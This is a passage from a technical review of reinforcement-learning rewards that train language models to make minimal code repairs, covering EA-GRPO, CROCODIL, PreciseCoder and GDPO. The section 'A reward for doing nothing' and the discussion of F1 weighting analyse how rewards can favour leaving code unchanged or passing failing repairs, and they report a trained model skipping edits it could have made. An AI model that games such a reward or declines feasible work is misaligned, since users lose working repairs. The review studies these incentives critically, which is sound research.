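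| Repair | Works? | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total += x` | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| `total += x` and a check for None | Yes | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| `total = sum(xs)` | Yes | 0.64 | −0.54 |
| `total -= x` | No | n/a | −0.20 |

If these four repairs made up a group, the mean reward would be about −0.24. Zhu and colleagues compare each reward with the group's mean, so the reference repair would get +0.34 and the version that calls `sum` would get −0.30. The broken repair would get +0.04, so training would make it slightly more likely and both longer working repairs less likely.

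This example exaggerates the problem because the program is so short. In a function of 100 tokens, or about ten lines in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, a model could fix a one-token bug and add about 43 tokens of unnecessary checks, roughly four lines, before its reward fell below the reward for failing. Every training program had a reference repair made by undoing planted bugs, so the model never had to choose between a large repair and none. If the model could repair a bug only by rewriting the program, the same reward would teach it to leave the program broken.

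Below the threshold, a route that makes larger edits must pass more often to earn the same expected reward. Suppose one route always produces the reference repair when it succeeds, and another produces repairs with an excess of e. The second route has the higher expected reward only if it passes more than 0.3 / (0.3 − e) times as often. With an excess of 0.15, it has to pass more than twice as often. In the earlier illustration, fixing passed 50% of the time and rewriting 70%, so rewriting would have the higher expected reward only if its excess were below about 0.09.

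The penalty also stays proportional to the excess, unlike EA-GRPO's. Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group's mean but not dividing by its standard deviation, so an excess of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.01 even if everything else in the group is perfect.

### Testing the parts of the subtractive reward

Zhu and colleagues also tried other versions of the reward, with these results on new types of bug:

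| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit distance and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Full reward | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

Adding the edit penalty to the correctness reward cut excess editing by almost three quarters, and the model repaired 19 more programs. This is further evidence that repairs didn't depend on large edits to pass.

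More surprisingly, a reward for edit size alone produced a 77.5% pass rate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they made the data. Every bug is a small planted change, so it can always be fixed with a small edit, and a model that makes edits of the right size will often find the correct fix. A reward for small edits might do much worse on bugs that need larger repairs.

This explanation seems incomplete. Excess edit distance is lowest when the model changes nothing, so a reward based on it alone should teach the model to return the buggy program, which always fails. Zhu and colleagues don't give the formula for the edit-only reward. It may have kept the fixed −0.2 for failures and dropped only the 0.1 for passing, in which case it still depended on correctness. The full reward also did only slightly better than the edit-only one. The pass rates differ by three programs, and the difference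 in excess edit distance (0.050 against 0.070) is no larger than the one Zhu and colleagues got by changing the number of attempts per program from 16 to 8.

Including cognitive complexity in the reward backfired. The model added more complexity than with any other version of the reward, including the one that rewarded only correctness. Zhu and colleagues suspect the score is too coarse for such local bugs. Most one-token repairs add no loop or branch, so a good edit and a slightly wasteful one usually get the same score.

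Small changes to the model were enough to teach it to make smaller edits. The very small add-on mentioned earlier had a rank of 1, the smallest possible, and left the excess at 0.166. Rank 16 reduced the excess to 0.087, and rank 64 reduced it to 0.051, about the same as training every weight. The pass rate stopped improving at rank 16. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more like a preference than a new skill, which fits the large effect of prompting.

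### Editing code that another model wrote

Developers often switch between AI assistants, so a model frequently has to edit code that another model wrote in another style. To test whether this matters, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, took Rust functions that merged pull requests had changed. Five models each wrote their own version of each function as it stood before the change, and a version counted only if it passed the existing tests. Each model then applied the pull request's change to every version. The changes included new features and renames as well as bug fixes.

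They scored each edit on a scale from 0, for the smallest edit that any of the five models made on that task, to 1, for the largest, because some versions need larger changes than others. The four open-weight models edited their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5-35B, for instance, averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on Olmo3-7B's. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such difference.

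Olmo3-7B made the largest edits of the five, about twice the size of the others' on some code, so Zhong and colleagues chose it for training. Their reward multiplies two scores:

```
R = similarity × execution

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × S_model / S_developer)
S = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

execution = 0.2 × builds
            + 0.4 × share of already passing tests that still pass
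            + 0.4 × share of failing tests that now pass
```

The similarity score adapts a formula from Li, Lou and colleagues, who divide a response's length by its group's average. Zhong and colleagues instead divide the size of the model's edit by the size of the developer's, so a larger task allows a larger edit. A fully correct edit of the developer's size earns 0.75. An edit that doesn't build earns nothing, however small.

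The training set was small, with 355 tasks, all on code by Qwen3.5-35B. The results below compare the untrained model, the untrained model with a strict prompt, and the trained model, in that order:

| Code written by | Passes every test | Relative edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16.9% / 12.3% / 19.1% | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.2% / 16.5% / 18.4% | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.22 |
| Olmo3-7B itself | 24.1% / 12.7% / 20.3% | 0.47 / 0.51 / 0.21 |
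| Olmo3.1-32B | 20.0% / 21.3% / 25.3% | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.4% / 19.3% / 20.9% | 0.45 / 0.52 / 0.15 |

Training more than halved the relative edit size and raised the pass rate on every other model's code. The pass rate fell on Olmo3-7B's own code, but that test had only 79 tasks.

The average edit to Qwen's code shrank from 413 characters to 233. Much of that reduction came from edits that didn't work. On the tasks where both the untrained and the trained model passed every test, the average fell only from 93 characters to 74. It fell from 157 to 106 on GPT-OSS's code and rose from 94 to 96 on Olmo3.1's. So the trained model improved mainly by no longer making very large edits that fail. One task was to add a single branch for a new processor type. The untrained model also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, which broke the build, while the trained model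 added only the branch.

Zhong and colleagues didn't train a model on the execution score alone, so we can't tell how much the similarity score contributed to the higher pass rate, or even to the smaller edits.

The strict prompt listed ten rules, such as preserving the control flow, the variable names and the style of error handling. It made edits slightly smaller on code from three models and larger on code from the other two. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't do what their training does, which holds for this prompt and this 7-billion-parameter model but is too broad as a general claim. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding one clause to the prompt reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

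### A reward for doing nothing

The CROCODIL reward can give a model about 0.6 for returning the function unchanged, a weakness that the other two rewards don't share to the same degree. An unchanged function has an S of 1, the minimum, so its similarity score is close to 1. If it builds, it gets 0.2 for that and another 0.4 for still passing every test it passed before.

A fully correct edit has an execution score of 1, so its reward equals its similarity score. That falls below 0.6 when

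```
1 / (1 + 0.33 × S_model / S_developer) < 0.6
S_model / S_developer > 2.02
```

An edit less than twice as long as the developer's can reach this point, because S multiplies characters by lines. If the developer changed 40 characters on two lines, S is 41 × 3 = 123. A correct edit of 70 characters on three lines has an S of 284 and earns 0.57, less than making no edit would.

The risk of failure further favours doing nothing. If an attempt either passes every test with an edit the same size as the developer's, for a reward of 0.75, or fails to build, for a reward of 0, it must succeed about 80% of the time to get a higher average reward than doing nothing. Before training, Olmo3-7B passed every test on only 12% to 24% of tasks.

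This incentive comes from the partial credit for building and for passing old tests, not from multiplying the two scores. With a pass/fail execution score, an unchanged function would earn 0 because it fails the new tests. Giving the new tests more weight would weaken the incentive. If they made up 0.8 of the execution score, an unchanged function would earn about 0.2, and a correct edit would earn more as long as its S was less than 12 times the developer's.

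The incentive was weaker in practice than in this calculation, because an unchanged function often didn't build. It had to work with the rest of the pull request, which may have changed the types or functions it relied on. The trained model returned the code unchanged on 375 of the 1,881 test tasks (19.94%). Only 32% of those functions built, and the rest would have earned nothing.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the code alone when it can't make the change. This fits the untrained model's results on the same 375 tasks, where only 25% of its edits built, so the trained model was mostly skipping tasks it would have failed anyway. When the trained model did edit Qwen's code, 43% of its edits built, compared with 34% of the untrained model's edits on those tasks, so inaction doesn't explain its higher build rate.

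The trained model also skipped changes that it could have made. Among the tasks that only the untrained model had solved, Zhong and colleagues found many in which the pull request had renamed something and the function needed to use the new name. One task required replacing the error type `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did so, but the trained model kept the old name and altered an unrelated line, leaving a character literal without its closing quote. If the old name no longer existed, keeping it would have broken the build and earned nothing in training either, so the model had probably learned a general reluctance to edit that it applied even where the reward didn't favour it.

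### Size penalties and bug-free code

When a program has no bug, a reluctance to edit should be an advantage. Zhan and colleagues gave the models they had trained with EA-GRPO the same 1,512 correct programs as before, with the usual prompt that claims there is a bug. The first two columns compare plain GRPO with EA-GRPO, and the last gives the share of changed programs that failed the tests:

| Model | No-op rate | Damage rate | Changed programs that failed |
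|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 19.3% → 43.3% | 17.8% → 18.8% | 22% → 33% |
| 9B | 30.7% → 47.0% | 11.4% → 13.5% | 16% → 25% |
| 27B | 26.9% → 44.4% | 12.6% → 16.6% | 17% → 30% |

The size penalty made all three models leave correct code unchanged far more often, even though they too had trained only on buggy programs. But they broke slightly more programs than after plain GRPO, because their remaining changes were more likely to do harm. The penalty probably removed mainly harmless additions, such as extra checks, while the models still altered conditions or constants where they wrongly detected a bug. A size penalty barely lowers the reward for a one-token change to a correct line, even though that change can break the program as thoroughly as a rewrite.

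## Rewards that check which edits were needed

A size penalty counts changed lines without checking what they did. PreciseCoder, a training method that Zhan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the tests to check which edits were needed. It rewards a repair for passing, as a pass/fail reward does, and adds a smaller reward based on how many bugs the model fixed and how many of its edited lines those fixes needed.

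### Scoring one repair

The check is the one from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*: the model's edit for each bug takes the place of the reference edit, and the bug counts as repaired only if the tests then pass. Recall is again the share of bugs repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repairs needed. PreciseCoder combines the two into an F1 score and adds it to the test result:

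```
F1     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

reward = 2/3 × test result + 1/3 × F1
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. A model that repairs one bug out of four with a perfect one-line edit has a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.4.

Suppose a 30-line function has two one-line bugs, and the model can get credit for up to three lines per bug, as on the benchmark's single-line set. Here are five possible outputs:

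| Output | Tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bugs repaired, nothing else changed | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 30 lines rewritten | Pass | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| One bug repaired, nothing else changed | Fail | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| One bug repaired, three needless lines | Fail | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Edits that repair nothing | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

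The rewrite gets credit for at most six of its 30 lines. It has the same F1 as the output that repaired one bug and changed three lines needlessly, so its reward is higher only because it passes the tests. A pass/fail reward would give 1 to the first two outputs and 0 to the other three.

The method differs from the benchmark only in setting recall to 1 whenever the whole program passes, even if the scorer couldn't match the edits to the bugs.

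The reward also gives partial credit for incomplete repairs, and it counts repaired bugs instead of passed tests. If the model repairs a program's only bug and breaks another line, the program fails, but the correct part of the edit still earns credit.

Zhan and colleagues chose F1 because it correlates with both of their aims, passing repairs and small edits. In samples from the untrained models, F1's correlation with passing was above 0.62, while small edit size had correlations with passing of only 0.13 and 0.14. Among passing repairs, F1's correlation with small edits was above 0.82. Part of the correlation between F1 and passing is built in, because every passing program has a recall of 1, but it still means that the two parts of the reward seldom conflict.

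### Standardizing the two parts separately

If GRPO standardized this reward as a single number, the weight of one third would cancel in any group where all the programs pass or all fail, just as EA-GRPO's β does. F1 would then have its full effect in those groups and a much smaller one in the others. PreciseCoder avoids this with a method from Nvidia that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed for training with several rewards. It standardizes each reward within the group first and applies the weights afterwards:

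```
A_i = 2/3 × z(test result)_i + 1/3 × z(F1)_i
```

Here z is how many standard deviations the rollout is from its group's mean. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, but GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and +1.41.

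They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for keeping correct answers short. GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO on four problem sets, with about as many overlong responses. When they added a third reward for running without errors, GDPO no longer passed a larger share of tests than GRPO, but its programs crashed less often and fewer of its responses were too long.

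For code repair, the difference shows in a group with one failure. Suppose four of six attempts at the 30-line function are clean two-line fixes, one is the passing rewrite, and one repairs nothing. The advantages, before the rescaling across the batch, are:

| Rollout | Pass/fail | EA-GRPO | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 small fixes | +0.45 | +0.46 | +0.53 |
| The passing rewrite | +0.45 | +0.39 | −0.02 |
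| The failure | −2.24 | −2.24 | −2.09 |

EA-GRPO reinforces the rewrite almost as much as the small fixes, while PreciseCoder leaves it roughly where it was.

PreciseCoder still magnifies small differences, though less than EA-GRPO does. If all six attempts pass, and five are perfect while one has a single needless line, that one gets an advantage of −0.75, compared with −2.24 under EA-GRPO. It would get the same −0.75 if it had rewritten the function. F1 keeps its weight of one third because it is standardized separately, and the rescaling multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor. Zhan and colleagues write that the weight of F1 makes no difference in groups like this, which is true of ordinary GRPO but not of separate standardization.

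The reward is also still a single number for each rollout, so training reinforces the unnecessary lines of a good repair along with the necessary ones.

### How much weight F1 can have

If F1 has too much weight, a tidy repair that fails could get a higher advantage than an untidy one that passes. Zhan and colleagues derive a weight λ below which this can't happen.

Let p be the share of the group that passes. After standardization, the test result is √((1−p)/p) for a passing program and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failing one. The gap between them is

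```
1 / √(p(1−p))
```

This is smallest when half the group passes, and then it equals 2.

F1 can reduce that gap by only so much. The squares of the standardized values in a group of G always add up to G, so for any two of them, a and b,

```
(a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2G
```

Two rollouts can therefore differ by at most √(2G) in standardized F1. They reach that limit when they lie equally far above and below the mean and all the others lie exactly on it. A passing program is sure to stay ahead if its smallest possible lead on the tests outweighs its largest possible deficit on F1:

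```
(1 − λ) × 2 > λ × √(2G)

λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))
```

The limit is about 0.37 for groups of six, just above PreciseCoder's weight of one third. It falls to exactly one third for groups of eight and 0.26 for groups of 16, so training with larger groups would require a smaller weight to keep the guarantee.

The 30-line function can produce the worst case. Suppose three attempts pass and three fail. Of the passing attempts, one is the full rewrite, with an F1 of 0.33, and two repair both bugs but change four needless lines, with an F1 of 0.5. Of the failing attempts, one repairs a single bug and changes nothing else, with an F1 of 0.67, and two repair one bug and change one needless line, with an F1 of 0.5. With a weight of one third on F1, the rewrite gets an advantage of +0.09 and the clean but incomplete repair gets −0.09. With a weight of one half, the rewrite gets −0.37 and the incomplete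 repair gets +0.37, so training would favour the program that fails.

Such groups are rare, and the guarantee may matter less in practice than in theory. When Zhan and colleagues tried F1 weights from 1/6 to 5/6 on the 4B model, the pass rate, precision and F1 score each varied by no more than 2.5 percentage points, although the highest weights let some failing programs outrank passing ones. Raising the weight from zero to 1/6 had a much larger effect, increasing precision from 33.4% to 63.6% and lowering the pass rate by 2.9 points.

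These runs used ordinary GRPO, which partly explains why the exact weight made so little difference. With GDPO, adding F1 didn't lower the 4B model's pass rate. That suggests separate standardization raises the pass rate by a few points, though the evidence is indirect and the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Groups where the tests give no signal

Zhan and colleagues included PreciseCoder's reward when they recalculated the rewards for one of their 4B training runs. All six rollouts passed in 51% of the groups, all six failed in 14%, and the rest were mixed. The advantages were all zero in 39% of groups under PreciseCoder, compared with 65% under a pass/fail reward and 48% under EA-GRPO.

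EA-GRPO and PreciseCoder each restore a signal in roughly a third of the all-passing groups. The difference between them comes entirely from the groups in which every rollout failed. EA-GRPO gives every failure 0, so it can't rank them, whereas PreciseCoder can give a higher reward to an attempt that repaired one of two bugs than to one that repaired neither. This restored a signal in about nine of the 14 percentage points.

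Little of the remaining 39% is wasted. For 33 of those 39 percentage points, all six rollouts made exactly the same correct fix, so no attempt was better than the others.

### PreciseCoder, EA-GRPO and RECAP compared

Zhan and colleagues tested the trained models on the 1,205 held-out programs and the 1,512 correct programs described earlier. They trained PreciseCoder three times at 4B and 9B and report the averages. The 27B figures come from one run, and the team did not train RECAP at that size.

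| Model | Training | Pass rate | Precision | Lines edited | No-op rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Pass/fail | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B | RECAP | 38.1% | 59.8% | 2.9 | 39.6% | 18.2% |
| 4B | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| 4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | Pass/fail | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
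| 9B | RECAP | 47.6% | 66.1% | 2.7 | 44.1% | 15.7% |
| 9B | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B | Pass/fail | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| 27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

PreciseCoder cut the average edit to about three lines, and its pass rate stayed close to that of pass/fail training or rose above it.

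But EA-GRPO, which uses a simple size penalty, achieves 94% of PreciseCoder's reduction in edited lines at 4B and 9B, and 98% at 27B. It also achieves 82% of PreciseCoder's gain in precision at 4B, 97% at 9B and 94% at 27B, although this measure should favour PreciseCoder, which is trained partly on precision.

PreciseCoder's main advantage on buggy programs is therefore its pass rate, which is 2.0, 3.2 and 2.0 points higher than EA-GRPO's. Although PreciseCoder scores higher in all three comparisons, each gap is small and could be partly due to chance. The three PreciseCoder runs had a standard deviation of 0.9 points at 4B and 1.9 at 9B, and EA-GRPO has only one result for each size.

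Zhan and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves in both comparisons. For EA-GRPO, they reused the gate of 0.8 and the weight of 0.05 that Ke and colleagues selected for an older 7B model and groups of eight. Ke and colleagues warn that the best settings vary with the difficulty of the data, so EA-GRPO might do better with settings chosen for the models in this comparison.

The RECAP comparison is less fair because RECAP was used to shorten repairs by the original models, before any reinforcement learning. Those repairs had pass rates of 36.5% at 4B and 41.2% at 9B. RECAP raised both rates while cutting the edits from about 15 and 14 lines to fewer than three. Zhan and colleagues describe its result as a fall from the 55.1% achieved by the model trained with pass/fail rewards, but RECAP never received that model's repairs. A better test would be to give it those repairs.

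Their version also lacked the preference stage that had made up for broken patches in Luo and colleagues' original experiments. Zhan and colleagues tried adding one, but it didn't improve their refiner.

They also used the edit scores to choose examples for two simpler kinds of training. For supervised training, the original model wrote 16 repairs of each program and learned from the passing ones with the best scores. For DPO, it learned to prefer high-scoring repairs to low-scoring ones. At 4B, the supervised model passed 41.2% of the tasks and edited 10.2 lines on average, while the DPO model passed 51.5% and edited 8.7 lines. Selecting good examples helped, but much less than using the score as a reward during reinforcement learning.

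### Behaviour on correct programs

PreciseCoder and EA-GRPO differ most clearly in how often they break working code. PreciseCoder's damage rate is lower than EA-GRPO's by 5.3 points at 4B, 1.7 at 9B and 5.5 at 27B. Both leave many more correct programs unchanged than pass/fail training does, although neither was trained on correct programs. PreciseCoder's no-op rate is modestly higher than EA-GRPO's, and at 4B the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

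This is partly because PreciseCoder's remaining changes do less harm. Of the correct programs that the 4B models changed, 26% failed the tests after training with PreciseCoder and 33% after EA-GRPO. At 27B the figures were 20% and 30%, while at 9B they were nearly equal. Training on failed attempts may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. EA-GRPO gives a reward of 0 both to a one-line change in the wrong place and to a one-line change that fixes one of two bugs, while PreciseCoder rewards only the second.

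PreciseCoder also does better with the prompt that allows a model to leave the program unchanged. After training with PreciseCoder, the three models returned 71.9%, 73.7% and 80.4% of the programs unchanged, slightly more than the original models' 68.3%, 71.0% and 75.5%. After training with EA-GRPO, the rates were lower than the original models', at 57.0% for the 4B model and 67.7% for the 9B model.

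It's less clear how the models decide to leave code alone. With the usual prompt, the 9B PreciseCoder model used its entire reasoning allowance on 99% of the correct programs. It suggested possible bugs about 28 times per 1,000 words, compared with 11 for the pass/fail model, and the more it suggested, the more often it returned the code unchanged. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it proposes bugs, tests them and rejects them. However, its reasoning was very repetitive. The most repeated sentence appeared an average of 195 times per response. The model may therefore have left some programs unchanged because it was still repeating itself when its allowance ran out.

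### Which parts of the reward matter

To separate the effects of precision and recall, Zhan and colleagues trained the 4B model with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Pass rate | Precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Test result × precision | 52.6% | 63.1% | 3.3 |
| F1 only | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| 2/3 test result + 1/3 precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
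| 2/3 test result + 1/3 recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| 2/3 test result + 1/3 F1, recall as measured | 52.2% | 66.1% | 2.8 |
| 2/3 test result + 1/3 F1, recall set to 1 on a pass | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

Adding precision alone made the edits small but lowered the pass rate by almost three points. Adding recall alone gave the highest pass rate in the table, with somewhat larger edits.

With the recall reward, the average edit fell from 13.8 lines to 3.8, which is surprising because recall doesn't penalize extra lines. One likely reason is that, in this version, a passing rewrite could lose credit when the scorer failed to match it to the bugs. Recall also rewards partial repairs, which may teach the model to find bugs instead of replacing the code around them.

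Someone who cares mainly about working repairs might prefer this version to PreciseCoder. Its pass rate was two points higher, and it edited less than one extra line per program. But these results come from a single run, so the difference in pass rate isn't certain.

Setting recall to 1 for passing programs also seems to matter. Without that rule, the pass rate averaged 52.2% over three runs, about three points lower than with it.

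### What the method requires

PreciseCoder needs a reference repair for every training program, whereas EA-GRPO needs only the tests. Programs with planted bugs already have a reference repair. For other programs, Zhan and colleagues suggest using developers' patches or a model's own passing repairs, both of which may contain needless changes. These changes should do less harm in PreciseCoder than in SWE-RL, which rewards similarity to the whole patch, because PreciseCoder uses the tests to determine which of the model's lines count. Still, a failed attempt could get a lower recall score for leaving out an unrelated change, and a long reference edit would allow a rewrite to receive credit for more lines.

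The tests also limit which edits count as needed. If a model adds a sensible check for an empty list and no test uses an empty list, the check lowers the model's precision.

Zhan and colleagues trained and tested only on Python. The scoring compares lines and runs tests, so it should also work in other languages where buggy programs, reference repairs and tests are available, but they have not tried it.

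The extra test runs added 5% to 7% to the training time on short programs with single-line bugs, but they could add much more on other code. The search procedure in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* can require up to 165 additional test runs for a 30-line block covering two one-line bugs. This is practical when the tests finish in a fraction of a second. In a repository where they take several minutes, scoring a single rewrite could take hours unless the runs happened in parallel.

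## Whether the trained behaviour carries over to other code and settings

Most of the models were trained on short functions with planted bugs, and most of the tests used similar functions. Developers also want repairs in other languages and in large projects, often from an agent that works in several steps. A few experiments have tested trained models in these settings.

### Other programming languages

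Ke and colleagues tested their Python-trained models on Verilog and their Verilog-trained models on Python. When they trained the 7B model on Python with a pass/fail reward, its Verilog pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Its fix_1@1, which counts only passing repairs no larger than the reference, fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Among the repairs that passed, the share no larger than the reference fell from 64% to 22%.

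Training the same model directly on Verilog reduced that share further, to 12%, but also raised the pass rate by 11 points. After the Python training, the model made larger edits in Verilog without repairing more programs, although such edits may have helped it in Python.

The models trained with EA-GRPO on Python kept a stable pass rate in Verilog, and their fix_1@1 rose. Ke and colleagues conclude that the size penalty teaches a model to locate errors and reuse correct code. A simpler explanation may be that training on Python gives a model no practice in writing Verilog, so it makes fewer mistakes when it has less Verilog to write.

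Zhu and colleagues tested their edit-penalised models on real bugs in Java. They had trained the models only on Python programs with planted bugs, and they used the bugs in Defects4J that developers had fixed within a single method:

| Model | Pass rate | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 7.4% → 7.0% | 51.9 → 35.3 | 0.114 → 0.060 |
| 14B | 14.9% → 14.5% | 40.3 → 34.5 | 0.105 → 0.074 |

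The edits shrank in both cases, and the pass rates hardly changed. But the models repaired so few bugs that the averages cover only a small number of repairs, which may not be of the same bugs before and after training. The preference for small edits did carry over to the other language, but the test doesn't include a model trained on a pass/fail reward, so it can't show how one would have compared.

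### Longer bugs and whole repositories

Zhan and colleagues trained PreciseCoder only on single-line bugs, then tested it on PDB-Wild, where the bugs are longer and many are in repository files. The precision columns show the change from the original model, in percentage points:

| Model | Precision, pass/fail training | Precision, PreciseCoder | Lines edited, original → PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
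| 4B | −2.7 | +20.3 | 37.8 → 10.8 |
| 9B | +0.1 | +16.7 | 33.9 → 12.0 |
| 27B | −9.0 | +20.2 | 18.4 → 6.8 |

PreciseCoder's pass rate was also 10 to 13 points above the original model's at every size, and it beat EA-GRPO on both pass rate and precision. Its edits averaged 7 to 12 lines here, compared with about three on single-line bugs, so the models had not simply learned to stop after three lines.

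Several of the researchers behind PreciseCoder also created PDB-Wild, and the benchmark calculates precision in much the same way as the reward does. SWE-bench Verified is a more independent test. Zhan and colleagues ran their models on it in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search a repository, edit files and run commands. Patch size is the average number of changed lines beyond the developer's patch, for resolved issues only:

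| Model | Training | Issues resolved | Extra lines compared with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Pass/fail | 28.1% | +58% |
| 9B | EA-GRPO | 27.1% | +37% |
| 9B | PreciseCoder | 32.7% | +29% |
| 27B | None | 67.9% | +62% |
| 27B | Pass/fail | 69.5% | +47% |
| 27B | PreciseCoder | 70.8% | +42% |

The original 9B model resolved 25.9% of issues. PreciseCoder beats pass/fail training by 4.6 points at 9B but by only 1.3 at 27B. With 500 issues, chance can easily move a score by two points, so there may be no real difference at 27B.

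Zhan and colleagues write that PreciseCoder is the only method that resolves more issues without inflating patches or damaging correct code. Their 27B results don't support the claim about patch size, because pass/fail training also raised the resolution rate and reduced the extra lines from 62% to 47%.

The patch sizes are also hard to interpret because the extra edits may be mostly tests and documentation, as Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches for this benchmark. If so, a model could make its patches smaller by writing fewer tests, which isn't obviously an improvement. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The tests the agents had added caught 68% of these bugs, and 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

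The clearest evidence of restraint comes from repositories that needed no repair because Zhan and colleagues had applied the developer's patch before the agent started. The original 27B model broke 11.0% of these repositories. Pass/fail training raised this to 13.1%, and PreciseCoder lowered it to 8.9%. PreciseCoder had also done the least damage to short correct programs, but pass/fail training had made the 27B model break fewer of those.

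### Training on single answers and training as an agent

A model that learned to write a complete program in one answer may edit differently when it has to use tools. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a small agent on the 1,205 held-out programs. The model had up to five turns, and in each it could view the file, replace a piece of text or submit. It could not run the tests. A replacement worked only if the old text matched the file exactly and appeared there only once.

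The 9B PreciseCoder model had a precision of 67.7% when it gave single answers, but only 52.6% when it worked as an agent. The pass/fail model's precision as an agent was 42.9%, though its pass rate was 2.9 points higher than PreciseCoder's. Some of PreciseCoder's advantage carried over, but much of it was lost. An agent's edits accumulate from turn to turn, and a wrong guess stays in the file unless the model uses another turn to undo it.

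Zhan and colleagues then trained a 9B model with PreciseCoder as a multi-turn agent on the same tasks. Its precision as an agent was 67.4%, almost the same as the single-answer model's on single answers. Its pass rate was 56.3%, the highest of their 9B models in this setting but below the 62.5% that PreciseCoder reached with single answers. Practice with the tools probably accounts for part of the improvement, since the single-answer model had never used them.

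The single-answer PreciseCoder model trailed the pass/fail model in this small agent but beat it in SWE-agent, which is a little surprising. The two settings differ in almost every way, including the number of steps, the type of bug and whether the model can run code.

The LinkedIn project that trained an agent to repair failed builds provides stronger evidence that gains may not carry over to a different setting. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues used a simplified environment for reinforcement learning because the real one was too slow. In the simplified environment, the agent worked on one error at a time and had up to 30 steps. The full system allowed up to 50 steps and could move on to new errors, look up other possible fixes and try again. Reinforcement learning produced the seven-point gain mentioned earlier in tests in the simplified environment, but only a marginal gain in the full system.

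Training in the full system did not carry over to the simplified environment either. A model fine-tuned on successful runs from the full system succeeded 12.3% of the time in that system, close to GPT-4.1's 15.1%, but did no better than the original model in the simplified environment. Both environments used the same company's repositories and nearly the same tools. The reward was pass/fail, so the experiment gives no evidence about edit size, but it suggests that a model trained on single functions needs testing in the system where people will use it.

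### Edit-aware training on repositories

Nobody appears to have independently replicated PreciseCoder since October 2026. Zhan and colleagues' runs of EA-GRPO on newer models count as an independent replication, although they confirmed its smaller edits more clearly than its pass rates.

No one seems to have trained an agent on whole repositories with a reward that checks which of its edits were needed. Two recent methods come close in different ways. The first, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), trains repository agents with a test-based reward and has the model compare its own attempts at the same issue. The comparisons add a small bonus or penalty, limited so that every passing attempt still scores above every failing one. They cover how the agent searched, edited and checked its work, but the method doesn't separately measure unnecessary changes.

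*AiXapply* (2026) does penalise unnecessary changes, but for an easier task. Its models receive a file and an edit that somebody has already written, and must insert the edit correctly. The reward is

```
R = max(0, 1 − α × errors in the edited region
              − β × changes outside it)
```

where α and β are fixed weights. The correct result is known exactly, so any change outside the region is a mistake. In a repair, the model also has to decide where the region is.

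Checking edits with tests would be harder in a repository than in a short function. When Goel and colleagues undid each code block in developers' patches, 33% of the blocks made no difference to the benchmark's test results. The average per patch is lower because large patches contain more of these blocks. Under their second check, only 3% looked unneeded. Although that check favours developers, the gap suggests that a reward based on the tests alone would penalise a lot of code that developers had a reason to write.

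Goel and colleagues propose removing unneeded blocks from agents' patches before using them for supervised training. They haven't tried the training, but they tested a way of trimming finished patches that uses only the agent's own tests and the repository's existing ones. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer resolved the issue. A training set made this way would include some broken repairs unless the full benchmark tests filtered them out.

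### General coding ability

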